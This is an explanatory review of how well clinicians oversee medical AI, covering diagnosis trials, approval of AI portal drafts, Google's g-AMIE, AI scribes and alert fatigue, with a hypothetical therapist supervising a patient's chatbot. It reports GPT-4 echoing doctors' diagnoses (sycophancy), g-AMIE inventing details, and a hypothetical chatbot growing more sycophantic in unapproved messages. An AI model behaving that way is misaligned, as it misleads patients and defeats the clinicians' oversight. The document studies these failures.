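If advice does harm because it arrives before a clinician has made up her mind, asking her to answer first should help. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. The trial used GPT-4 with written instructions to analyse each case separately from the doctor and then lay out where the two agreed and disagreed. Seventy US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six vignettes in an hour. In one group the model answered first, while in the other the doctors wrote down their own answers and then pasted them into the system along with the case.

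Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the model gave a second opinion and 85% when they saw its answer first. The 3-point gap between the two orders could easily be chance, and the trial was designed to detect a gap of about 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. In the second-opinion group, doctors' scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases after they consulted the model, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12. The trial planted no errors in the model's advice, so ordinary advice made the decision worse in those 12 cases.

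This trial is also the source of the 58-case analysis that Amoei and colleagues cite. The model was instructed to complete its own analysis before considering the doctor's, so it should have made little difference which of them answered first. Everett and colleagues noticed signs in the transcripts that the model hadn't followed this instruction, and checked a random sample. The model's diagnoses matched the clinician's in 14 of 29 cases when it answered second, but in only 1 of 29 when it answered first. The effect on recommended next steps was smaller, with a complete match in 52% of cases when the model answered second and 24% when it answered first. Everett and colleagues planned this analysis only after the trial, and the sample is small, but the difference in diagnoses is hard to attribute to chance. They connect the result to sycophancy.

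The doctors could not easily have noticed that the model was echoing them. Almost all of them said that seeing its recommendations made them more confident in their diagnoses, and for those who answered first, some of that confidence probably came from reading their own ideas back. The same could happen to a therapist. Suppose she tells a language model that Lena seems to be standing up for herself at last, and asks it to review the transcripts. If it agrees, she has learned very little. Asking for an independent opinion may not help, since Everett and colleagues had instructed their model to give one. It would be safer to get the model's assessment before giving it hers.

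Doctors who answer first seem to hold on to their own judgment better than the model did. Bentegeac and colleagues had doctors commit to a diagnosis in complex kidney cases before seeing a fixed suggestion from GPT-5. Only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. This probably overstates the doctors' resistance, because the 69 appear to include cases in which the suggestion was also correct. The doctors also resisted good advice, correcting their answers in only 85 of the 178 cases where they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. They ended with the right diagnosis among their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for doctors without AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

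This stubbornness is a drawback in a doctor trying to reach a diagnosis, but it may be worth accepting in a supervisor, whose task is to catch the cases in which the AI is wrong. In *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that clinicians gained more from AI when they saw its output together with the case than when they made a judgment first. This finding concerns overall performance. If the AI is usually right, the order that makes clinicians follow it more closely will raise their average score, but it may also make them worse at noticing its mistakes.

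### When doctors and AI do better together

People working with AI usually do better than people alone, but often worse than the AI alone. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, not all of them medical. People did better with AI than without it in 85% of the studies, but on average the combination did slightly worse than the better of the two alone, especially in decision-making tasks.

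In medicine, the estimates are still too uncertain to guide a clinic. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies comparing clinicians who used language models with clinicians who didn't. Only two could be pooled to estimate the effect on scores covering both diagnosis and management. The pooled estimate was a gain of 4.9 points with language models, but the prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result might fall, ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

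Jackson and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether AI helps experts or non-experts more. It helped both about equally in nine studies, non-experts more in six, and experts more in two. Experts followed wrong advice less often in the two studies that examined this, but expertise is only partial protection. In a mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions, which built up their trust, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

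Explanations of the AI's advice improved clinicians' performance in five of the 13 studies that measured this effect, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made wrong advice more damaging because clinicians found it more convincing. Language models can produce fluent explanations for wrong answers as well as right ones, so a therapist can't safely assume that a well-argued reply is sound.

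Doctors can also trust AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but access to it did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave its output too little weight. A supervising therapist could likewise dismiss an alert system's accurate warnings about a patient she believes she knows well.

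Sánchez suggests that the results depend on how easily a clinician can check the advice. A radiologist can look at the spot that software marks on a scan, but checking a diagnosis that a language model proposes in confident prose takes about as much reasoning as reaching one from scratch. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Lena's therapist can look up the advice about the antidepressant in a minute. To check what the chatbot told Lena about her sister, the therapist would need to know what happened between the two of them, and she has heard only Lena's side.

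Most of this research measures how accurate clinicians are overall when they use AI. But a supervisor's value depends on the share of the AI's errors that she catches, which can be low even when overall accuracy is high. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and its supervisor approves everything, the pair is also right 95% of the time, though she has caught no errors. Only 13 of the 45 studies in Jackson's review reported results separately for correct and incorrect advice.

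### From a doctor's own case to a patient's chatbot

A brief from AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality research, describes clinicians as shifting from decision-makers to reviewers of AI output, and warns that people don't always review consistently. The doctors in these trials were only partly reviewers, because the advice was addressed to them and they had to decide the case. Lena's therapist, by contrast, reads a transcript of advice the chatbot has already given Lena, who may have acted on it.

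Some of these differences favour the therapist. She has no diagnosis of her own to finish, so she can give the reply her full attention. She may also know how things turned out, a clue the trial doctors didn't have. If Lena arrives dizzy and irritable after stopping her medication, the therapist has a reason to look for the advice that led to it.

The doctors in these trials also had an easier task than a therapist reviewing chatbot conversations. Qazi's participants had 12.5 minutes per case, while a therapist who sets aside ten minutes for Lena's ten conversations has one minute for each. The doctors also had to answer every vignette, which forced them to think about the case, whereas a therapist can read a conversation without deciding what the chatbot should have said. If she read Lena's midnight message with the reply hidden and noted what a good response would contain, she would be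 more likely to notice that the chatbot never asked about suicide. The kidney trial offers some indirect support for this method, but none of these trials tested it on conversations with patients.

The trials also used much higher error rates than a chatbot used in care should have. Qazi and colleagues made half the advice wrong, and the mammography experiment made 30% of the later suggestions wrong. Frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious, and research on rare targets suggests that reviewers miss more when problems are uncommon. The trials show that clinicians are susceptible to wrong advice, but a clinic can't use them to predict how many errors a supervising therapist would miss.

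The trials also provide little evidence about therapists. Of the 45 studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 36 concerned diagnosis, two took place in real clinical settings and one included mental health professionals. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* warns of automation bias in psychological practice, but the trial it cites as a clear demonstration tested physicians. The trials' findings apply best to errors that resemble a wrong diagnosis, such as the advice about the antidepressant, where a reference answer exists and one reply contains the whole mistake.

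The quarrel with the sister differs from the cases in these trials in two ways. Experienced therapists could disagree about whether any one of the chatbot's replies was wrong, so their judgments would be hard to score in a trial. Also, each planted error was contained within a single case. Doctors in these trials never had to find a fault that was visible only by comparing the advice on the sixth case with the advice on the first.

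## Simulations: clinicians approving what AI tells patients

Doctors in the diagnosis trials received AI advice for their own decisions, but when a clinician approves AI advice before release, the advice is meant for the patient. Hospitals already work this way in patient portals, the secure websites where patients send questions to their care team. Software drafts a reply, and a doctor or nurse edits and sends it. More than 100 health systems use generative AI this way, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

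### Errors planted in draft replies

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro, Handley, McCurry and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation that tested how well doctors check such drafts. In it, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington reviewed AI replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the replies contained errors. As Medical Economics describes them, one misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

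In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error. On average, they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician addressed all four. Between 35% and 45% sent a given faulty draft without edits, and another four to eight physicians per error edited the draft but left the mistake in. A clinic that counted edits to check whether reviewers were paying attention would have credited those physicians with a careful review.

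Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use. Biro's team suggests that a run of sound drafts made the physicians complacent. Reviewing eighteen messages is a short task compared with Mackworth's experiments, so misplaced trust seems likelier than fatigue. But every physician worked from AI drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have overlooked the blood clot when writing their own reply. Some may also not have known the current vaccination guidance.

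The physicians stopped only about a third of the faulty replies. They may have been less careful than usual because no real patient was at risk. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, which should have given them more reason for suspicion than a good system would.

A pilot on real hospital wards at NYU Langone Health in New York had similar results. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the hospital-stay summaries written by AI than of those written by physicians. Senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

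### A chatbot that may ask but not advise

Google researchers tried to avoid the delay that approval causes in a live conversation by letting a chatbot interview patients freely while a physician controlled the advice. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe the system, called g-AMIE, which ran on the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash. It works in four steps:

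1. One component interviews the patient by text. It first asks broadly about symptoms and history, then asks narrower questions to choose between possible diagnoses, and finally has the patient check a summary.
2. A guardrail component reads each reply before the patient does. If the reply contains a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient, it rewrites the reply, with up to three attempts.
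3. Another component writes a clinical note with four parts (the patient's account, objective findings, assessment and plan) and drafts a message telling the patient the likely diagnosis and next steps.
4. A physician opens a screen that shows the full transcript beside the note and the message. She can edit both, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

To test it, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. They played each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice and write a note and message. Twenty physicians with more experience then acted as overseers. They didn't know who had conducted each interview and were told to behave as if they were responsible for the outcome. Nineteen other physicians rated the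 interviews, the notes before and after editing, and the overseers' decisions.

| Result, as a share of the 60 scenarios | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewer gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis was correct (automated scoring) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overseer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
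| Overseer's edits improved diagnostic quality | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20% |
| Raters judged the overseer's decision appropriate | 50.0% | 28.3% | 40.0% |

Overseeing g-AMIE took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full consultation. But those consultations came from an earlier study in which physicians also worked by text, so the time saved over an ordinary appointment could differ. The table also isn't a fair comparison between professions, because the human interviewers had no training in typing to patients or in holding back advice. Vedadi and colleagues, whose work Google's parent company funded, warn against ranking them on these results.

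### Edits that don't help

The overseers thought about 40% of the sections they read needed a clinically relevant edit. Independent raters found that in g-AMIE's 60 cases, the edits improved diagnostic quality in 4, reduced it in 13 and made no difference in 43. The edits also tended to worsen g-AMIE's choice of tests, but they improved its recommendations for follow-up. Raters judged the overseer's decision appropriate in 30 cases. In 26 they thought the overseer hadn't edited the message appropriately, and in the other 4 they thought there was too little information to send one.

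A reviewer who changes a good draft can easily make it worse. g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was right about four times in five, so overseers had more chances to spoil a correct diagnosis than to fix a wrong one. The human interviewers' notes started out weaker, and the overseers improved them more often. Vedadi and colleagues add that some of this pattern could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to move back towards the average on a second measurement.

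The 13 cases also aren't a count of harmed patients, because overseers often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting its reasons for preferring one diagnosis, and a rater could mark that down even if the patient lost nothing. The overseers were also good at removing details that g-AMIE had invented, but the rating scales captured this skill poorly. They had no training in the task and would have liked to contact patients directly. Even so, experienced physicians with the full transcript did not measurably improve diagnosis on average. This weakens the assumption that a clinician's approval makes a chatbot's advice safer.

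Approval rates are also a poor guide to quality. Overseers sent the same share of messages for g-AMIE as for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but raters judged their decision appropriate much more often in g-AMIE's cases.

Biro's experiment measured only the errors that physicians left in the faulty drafts, so it could not show whether they spoiled any of the 14 sound ones. A complete account needs both. Let e be the share of drafts that contain an error, s the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and h the share of good drafts that she makes worse. Her review reduces the number of faulty messages only if

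e × s > (1 − e) × h

In Biro's study, 22% of the drafts were faulty, and physicians corrected about a third of those. At those rates, a reviewer fixes more drafts than she spoils as long as she spoils fewer than 9.5% of the good ones. If only 2% of drafts are faulty and she still corrects a third of them, the limit falls to 0.7%, or about one good draft in 147. The formula is unfair to reviewers because it treats all errors as equal, when catching one missed case of ketoacidosis outweighs a great many clumsy edits. But it shows why having clinicians approve a chatbot's messages becomes harder to justify as the chatbot improves, unless they leave good drafts alone.

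A therapist could do the same kind of damage. Suppose a chatbot drafts an exercise in which Lena writes to her sister, and the draft includes advice to wait a day before sending the letter. The therapist finds the draft wordy and, while trimming it, cuts the advice to wait.

### How much clinicians would rewrite

Some of the disagreement between Google's overseers and raters may have been ordinary disagreement among doctors. Researchers at Dartmouth College measured how large such differences can be. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a rural health system. They used about 144,000 to train models and drew their test sets from the rest. No clinician edited a draft. Instead, an automated evaluator compared each AI draft with a reply that a clinician had written and combined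 two shares into one score:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

P is the share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply, and R is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. A score of 1 would mean the clinician had nothing to change. The best models scored 0.25 to 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as reducing the clinician's editing by about a quarter.

When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the score was also low, at 0.24, so a colleague's reply would need about as much rewriting as the best AI draft. Clinicians agreed especially little on treatment plans and on what a patient should do if things get worse. A large number of edits may therefore reflect a reviewer's preferences more than mistakes in the draft.

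Dartmouth's own article on the research, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, presents it as a warning that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing replies themselves. That is possible, but the researchers have not yet measured actual editing time. Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the team, guesses that drafts will help substantially only when physicians change less than 30% of the content.

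Studies of working inboxes have found that AI-drafted replies save little time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York. They used 19.4% of the drafts, and the drafts shortened the time to reply by 6.76%, or about 20 seconds according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. But the software also drafted replies to all the messages that staff never answered, 80% of the total, which gave staff more to read. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer messages.

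These clinicians look far more selective than the physicians in Biro's simulation. In one live system that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with minimal edits or none. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise reports that drafts in real-world pilots almost always needed edits. The simulation may overstate how often doctors send a draft untouched. Clinicians have reason to be cautious, because in a simulated set of 100 cancer patients' messages, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. But low use doesn't show that clinicians discard the dangerous drafts. The New York staff tended to prefer drafts that were short and full of information, and such drafts can still be wrong.

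Clinicians answering portal messages can also ignore a draft and write their own reply. A therapist who approves a chatbot's messages has less freedom to do that, because if she rewrites most of them, she is conducting the conversation herself. If she has little time, she will probably approve more messages while reading less of them.

### Noticing what is missing

The Dartmouth researchers also compared what clinicians and AI models put in their replies. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of replies and about medicines in 30%. Without special instructions, three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers asked about symptoms in 2% of their drafts and about medicines in 5%. The models proposed a treatment plan in 82% of drafts, while clinicians did so in 19% of replies. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous.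 The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

When the instructions described the topics a good reply should cover, the share of drafts with symptom questions rose to 26%, so developers can partly correct the omission. Larger and newer models may include more of these questions even without such instructions. Until they do so reliably, the clinician approving a draft has to think of any missing questions.

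Research on AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the clinical note for the doctor to sign, helps explain why that is difficult. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, had people read aloud 11 scripts based on real appointments while two commercial scribes took notes. Of the 44 notes, 31 contained errors. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. The researchers reason that omissions are harder to notice than false statements, because the doctor has to remember what the patient told her, perhaps after seeing several others, instead of just recognising that something on the page is wrong.

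*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at the University of California, Davis, in which doctors checked AI-generated notes of their own appointments. They found omissions in 18% of 356 notes and invented content in 11.5%. The doctors usually checked within hours, but they could report only the omissions they noticed, so the true share of notes with omissions may be higher. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, cites figures in which 16.7% of omissions could cause major harm, compared with 44% of invented sentences.

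Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, measured detection more directly in a preliminary study of 75 reviews of AI-written medical summaries. Clinicians working without help found 50.4% of the omissions. When software highlighted passages of the source that were probably missing from the summary, coverage rose to 79.0% with no increase in review time. The clinicians' own detection rose only to 60.3%, so the highlights accounted for much of the gain.

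Biro's portal experiment is evidence against a general rule that people see false statements more easily than omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) points out that physicians in the experiment caught both at roughly the same rate. They had the patient's message beside the draft, so they didn't have to remember the signs of a blood clot from an earlier conversation. That may be why omissions were no harder to catch, although no experiment has directly compared reviewing with the message in view and reviewing from memory. The physicians were also poor at catching false statements. Reviewers can do much better when errors are visible on the page. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

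Automated evaluators are bad at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues made pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error and tested whether a language model scored the flawed note lower. Across eight designs, the models did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact was added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Fox and colleagues argue that a model asked whether anything is missing has no text to examine. Models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, but the best version still found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. A clinic that adds a language model as a second checker shouldn't expect it to find the omissions its therapists miss.

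A chatbot can also fail to ask an important question, as Lena's did when it never asked about suicide. Comparing a note with the transcript can reveal an allergy that a scribe left out, but not a question that was never asked. g-AMIE's interviews had such gaps. The writers of each scenario listed ten warning signs worth asking about, and g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them on average. A good clinician wouldn't need to ask about all ten, but an overseer had to think of a missing one before judging whether it mattered.

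### Approving one reply at a time

Like the diagnosis trials, these studies all tested single episodes. Biro's physicians judged separate replies, Google's overseers saw one interview per case, and the scribes wrote up one appointment at a time.

Google's arrangement would have a further weakness if a company used it between therapy sessions. The guardrail holds back diagnoses and tailored recommendations, but the patient sees the rest of the conversation immediately. "It sounds as if your sister has always needed to be in control" is neither a diagnosis nor a recommendation, so the chatbot could tell Lena that on the first night and something slightly stronger on the next. The therapist would be approving exercises and plans while the chatbot became more sycophantic in messages that need no approval, which she could read in the transcript only after Lena had seen them.

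Requiring approval for every reply would close that gap but leave therapists to judge each small step separately. Researchers could use existing methods to test how well therapists do this. They could give therapists thirty draft replies to one invented patient, in order, each taking the patient's side slightly more than the last, and record when the therapists first object. A second group could see the first and last drafts side by side.

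## Hospital records: how clinicians respond to repeated alerts

With alert-based supervision, a therapist doesn't have to read every conversation or approve every reply, but the system depends on her taking each alert seriously, even after dozens of others. Hospitals have decades of records on how clinicians respond to similar alerts, mostly from software that checks prescriptions.

Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, describe how drug allergy alerts work at a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. When a doctor orders a drug, the software compares it with the patient's recorded allergies. If it finds the same drug or a related one, it halts the order and shows a message. The doctor can accept the warning or override it by choosing a reason from a list.

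In 2023 the system issued 101,492 allergy alerts about 9,111 patients, and clinicians overrode 98.9% of them. Many of the alerts were probably not worth heeding. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug in the allergy record, and in 70% of cases the patient had received the drug before, usually after the allergy was recorded. But clinicians overrode warnings about potentially life-threatening reactions almost as often as the rest (98.5% against 98.9%), and Masud and colleagues accept that some clinicians may have been overriding alerts out of habit.

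### What an override rate can show

Clinicians override alerts at high rates almost everywhere. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a range of 49% to 96% from earlier research. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reports a pooled rate of 79.8% across studies of warnings about harmful drug interactions.

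*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of whether clinicians were right to override alerts. In many of them, pharmacists or doctors checked the overrides against patients' charts and published guidelines. The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. It was at least 63% for allergy alerts but ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. Raters within a study usually agreed, so the variation probably comes from differences in the alert systems and the studies' criteria.

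Wrongly overriding an alert can harm patients. In an intensive care study that Poly and colleagues describe, researchers found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. But a high override rate may also mean that clinicians are correctly ignoring a bad system. Pharmaceutical Press describes an emergency department where staff overrode more than 90% of 382 alerts, only 28 of which were clinically appropriate.

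*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* argues that overriding an alert in a hospital does not by itself show fatigue, inattention or unsafe care. Similarly, a clinic that counted how many crisis alerts its therapists dismissed would learn little until someone read the conversations behind them.

### Overload or habit

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations of alert fatigue. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians get more information than they have time to sort and so miss useful warnings among the useless ones. The other is desensitisation, in which clinicians respond less to an alert the more often they see it. A hospital should send fewer useless alerts if the cause is overload, but retire old alerts or change how they look if it is desensitisation.

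The researchers used records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of community health centres in and around New York City, covering January 2010 to June 2013. The records included about 1.27 million reminders (for example, that a vaccination or diabetes test was due) and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them.

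Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. The likelihood of acceptance was 30% lower with each additional reminder, so a clinician who would otherwise accept 20% would accept 14%. About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year, and acceptance was 10% lower with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no difference. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings, which left little room for further decline.

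The researchers followed six newly launched reminders to look for desensitisation, which should have made acceptance peak early and then fall. Only a flu vaccination reminder for older patients showed that pattern, probably because many patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

Ancker and colleagues conclude that their data support overload rather than desensitisation, but the two are hard to separate here. They counted repeated reminders as a sign of overload because repeats seldom contain anything new, yet each repeat also exposes clinicians to the same message again, which could desensitise them. Six reminders are also a small sample, and they were introduced to clinicians who already saw thousands a year and may already have been clicking through them by habit.

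When a clinician overrode a reminder the first time it appeared for a patient, she overrode 87.9% of its later appearances for that patient, compared with 51.9% if she had accepted the first. The records don't show whether this difference comes from habit or from consistent judgment, since a good reason for rejecting a reminder in March often still holds in June.

Other evidence suggests that desensitisation matters more. In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Many said that alerts had made them anxious at first but later became something to click away. Some paid closer attention after making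 a mistake, until the habit came back. But the doctors also said that alerts they quickly dismissed sometimes made them think, which a log of overrides would not record.

*Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022), the study closest to mental health care, examined an alert for patients who had screened positive for depression. It found that doctors' adherence to the alert was strongly associated with how many alerts they had received over the past quarter. A therapist's response to a chatbot's crisis alert may likewise depend on how many other messages her clinic's software sends her.

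Recent reviews mostly show that researchers rarely measure alert fatigue itself. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined fatigue in measurable terms, using the number of alerts as a proxy. Only three of the reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose a better measure, a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline after allowing for other causes, but nobody has validated it yet. O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies, of which only five looked at what happened to patients.

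### Why most crisis alerts would be false

Even an accurate crisis detector will produce mostly false alarms, because few patients are in danger in any given week. Suppose 1,000 patients use a supervised chatbot and 5 of them are in real danger this week. The detector's sensitivity is 90%, so on average it flags 4.5 of the 5. Its specificity, the share of safe patients it correctly leaves unflagged, is 97%, so it also flags 3% of the other 995, or about 30 people. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that point to a real problem, is

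(5 × 0.90) / (5 × 0.90 + 995 × 0.03) = 4.5 / 34.35 = 13%

The clinic gets about 34 alerts, of which 4 or 5 are real. It can raise the alert threshold, but then the detector misses more people. The other rows in this table, whose figures are also invented, show this trade-off.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts per week | Real alerts per week | Positive predictive value | Missed cases per year |
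|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 98% | 90% | 104 | 4.9 | 5% | 5 |
| Original | 90% | 97% | 34 | 4.5 | 13% | 26 |
| Stricter | 75% | 99% | 14 | 3.8 | 27% | 65 |
| Strictest | 60% | 99.5% | 8 | 3.0 | 38% | 104 |

Moving from the original threshold to the strictest one would spare the clinic about 25 false alarms a week, but it would also miss 1.5 more patients in danger, or one for roughly every 17 false alarms avoided. If checking an alert takes five minutes, the clinic saves less than an hour and a half of work for each endangered patient it misses, which is far too little to justify the change.

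The strictest threshold looks less bad if staff stop responding to some alerts. Suppose staff who get 34 alerts a week at the original threshold act on only 60% of the real ones, and so reach 2.7 patients. If they get 8 alerts a week at the strictest threshold and give them their full attention, they reach all 3 patients it correctly flags. In this example, the strictest threshold does better once staff act on fewer than two-thirds of the real alerts at the original one. The hospital records make some loss of response plausible, but they don't show how large it would be for a message about suicide, which a therapist would presumably take more seriously than a vaccine reminder.

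A single therapist would also see far fewer alerts than Ancker's clinicians did. With 30 of the 1,000 patients, she would get about one a week, and a real one every seven or eight weeks. A company's central team might receive all 34 a week, which would put it in a position more like that of hospital staff. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system where 53,106 pop-up alerts for inpatients took up about 71 hours of staff time in a month. That is just under five seconds per alert, long enough to recognise a familiar message but not to read a conversation.

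False alarms would also be more common for some patients than for others. Someone who jokes about dying, or who has lived with suicidal thoughts for years, could set off the detector every week. Her therapist would then get the kind of repeated alert that the clinicians in Ancker's study tended to dismiss. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts*, a study of software that predicts suicide risk from health records, found that the added work depends on the alert threshold, how a clinic handles repeated alerts about one patient, and how many of the flagged risks clinicians already know about.

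Bad design also causes false alarms. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert about suicidal thoughts that relied on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's general problem list when it should have used the reason for admission. Nurses also had no way to respond from within the alert. A chatbot's detector could make a similar mistake by treating a patient's account of a suicide attempt ten years ago as a present danger. Grow Therapy has already had crisis alerts that fired too readily.

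Prescribing alerts appear when a doctor is already working on the order, but a crisis alert can arrive at any hour. In that respect, crisis alerts are more like those from wearable monitors that track hospital patients' vital signs. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* includes 48 studies of these alerts, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. In some hospitals, staff deliberately switched alarms off or avoided them.

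### Ways to reduce the burden

The simplest remedy is to remove alerts that rarely help. After a children's hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, pharmacists still overrode 86% of the remaining ones, down from 93% before the change, according to a before-and-after study that Ancker and colleagues cite.

Masud and colleagues estimate that their hospital could safely suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts, because the patients had already received the drug. They haven't tried it, and their estimate assumes that these patients tolerated the drug. If doctors were dismissing warnings out of habit, the earlier doses are weaker evidence that the warnings were wrong.

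The same logic would be dangerous in a crisis detector. A patient who has taken a drug ten times without a reaction probably isn't allergic to it, but surviving ten weeks of suicidal thoughts doesn't make a patient safe in the eleventh. A clinic could reasonably combine several alerts from one night into a single notification, but it should be much more reluctant to silence alerts just because the therapist already knows the patient is at risk.

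Another approach is to sort alerts by severity. Poly and colleagues recommend that software block a prescription only when the danger is serious, and show minor warnings without interrupting. A randomised trial, *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, gives some support for interrupting clinicians when the risk is serious. It covered 596 encounters with patients whom a statistical model had rated at high risk of a suicide attempt. Clinicians assessed patients in person more often after a pop-up than after a passive notice. The trial did not establish whether those assessments prevented any suicidal behaviour, which the investigators leave to larger trials.

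Sorting alerts by severity would mean an immediate call about Lena's midnight message and a note about milder signs of distress before her next appointment. The clinic would have to keep checking that the alerts in the urgent tier were urgent. *Special Issue on CDS Failures* describes a narrowly targeted hospital alert that was ineffective and very disruptive, and explains that counting how often alerts fire can miss this kind of disruption.

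Many systems also prompt clinicians for a reason when they override an alert, which is meant to make them think and to show which alerts need fixing. In Birmingham the most common answer, at 42.8%, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". But doctors there told Masud's team informally that they often expect the false alarms and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. Poly and colleagues found no confirmation that doctors who promised to monitor a patient had done so. A therapist who must choose from a menu could likewise click "already discussed in session" whether or not it was true.

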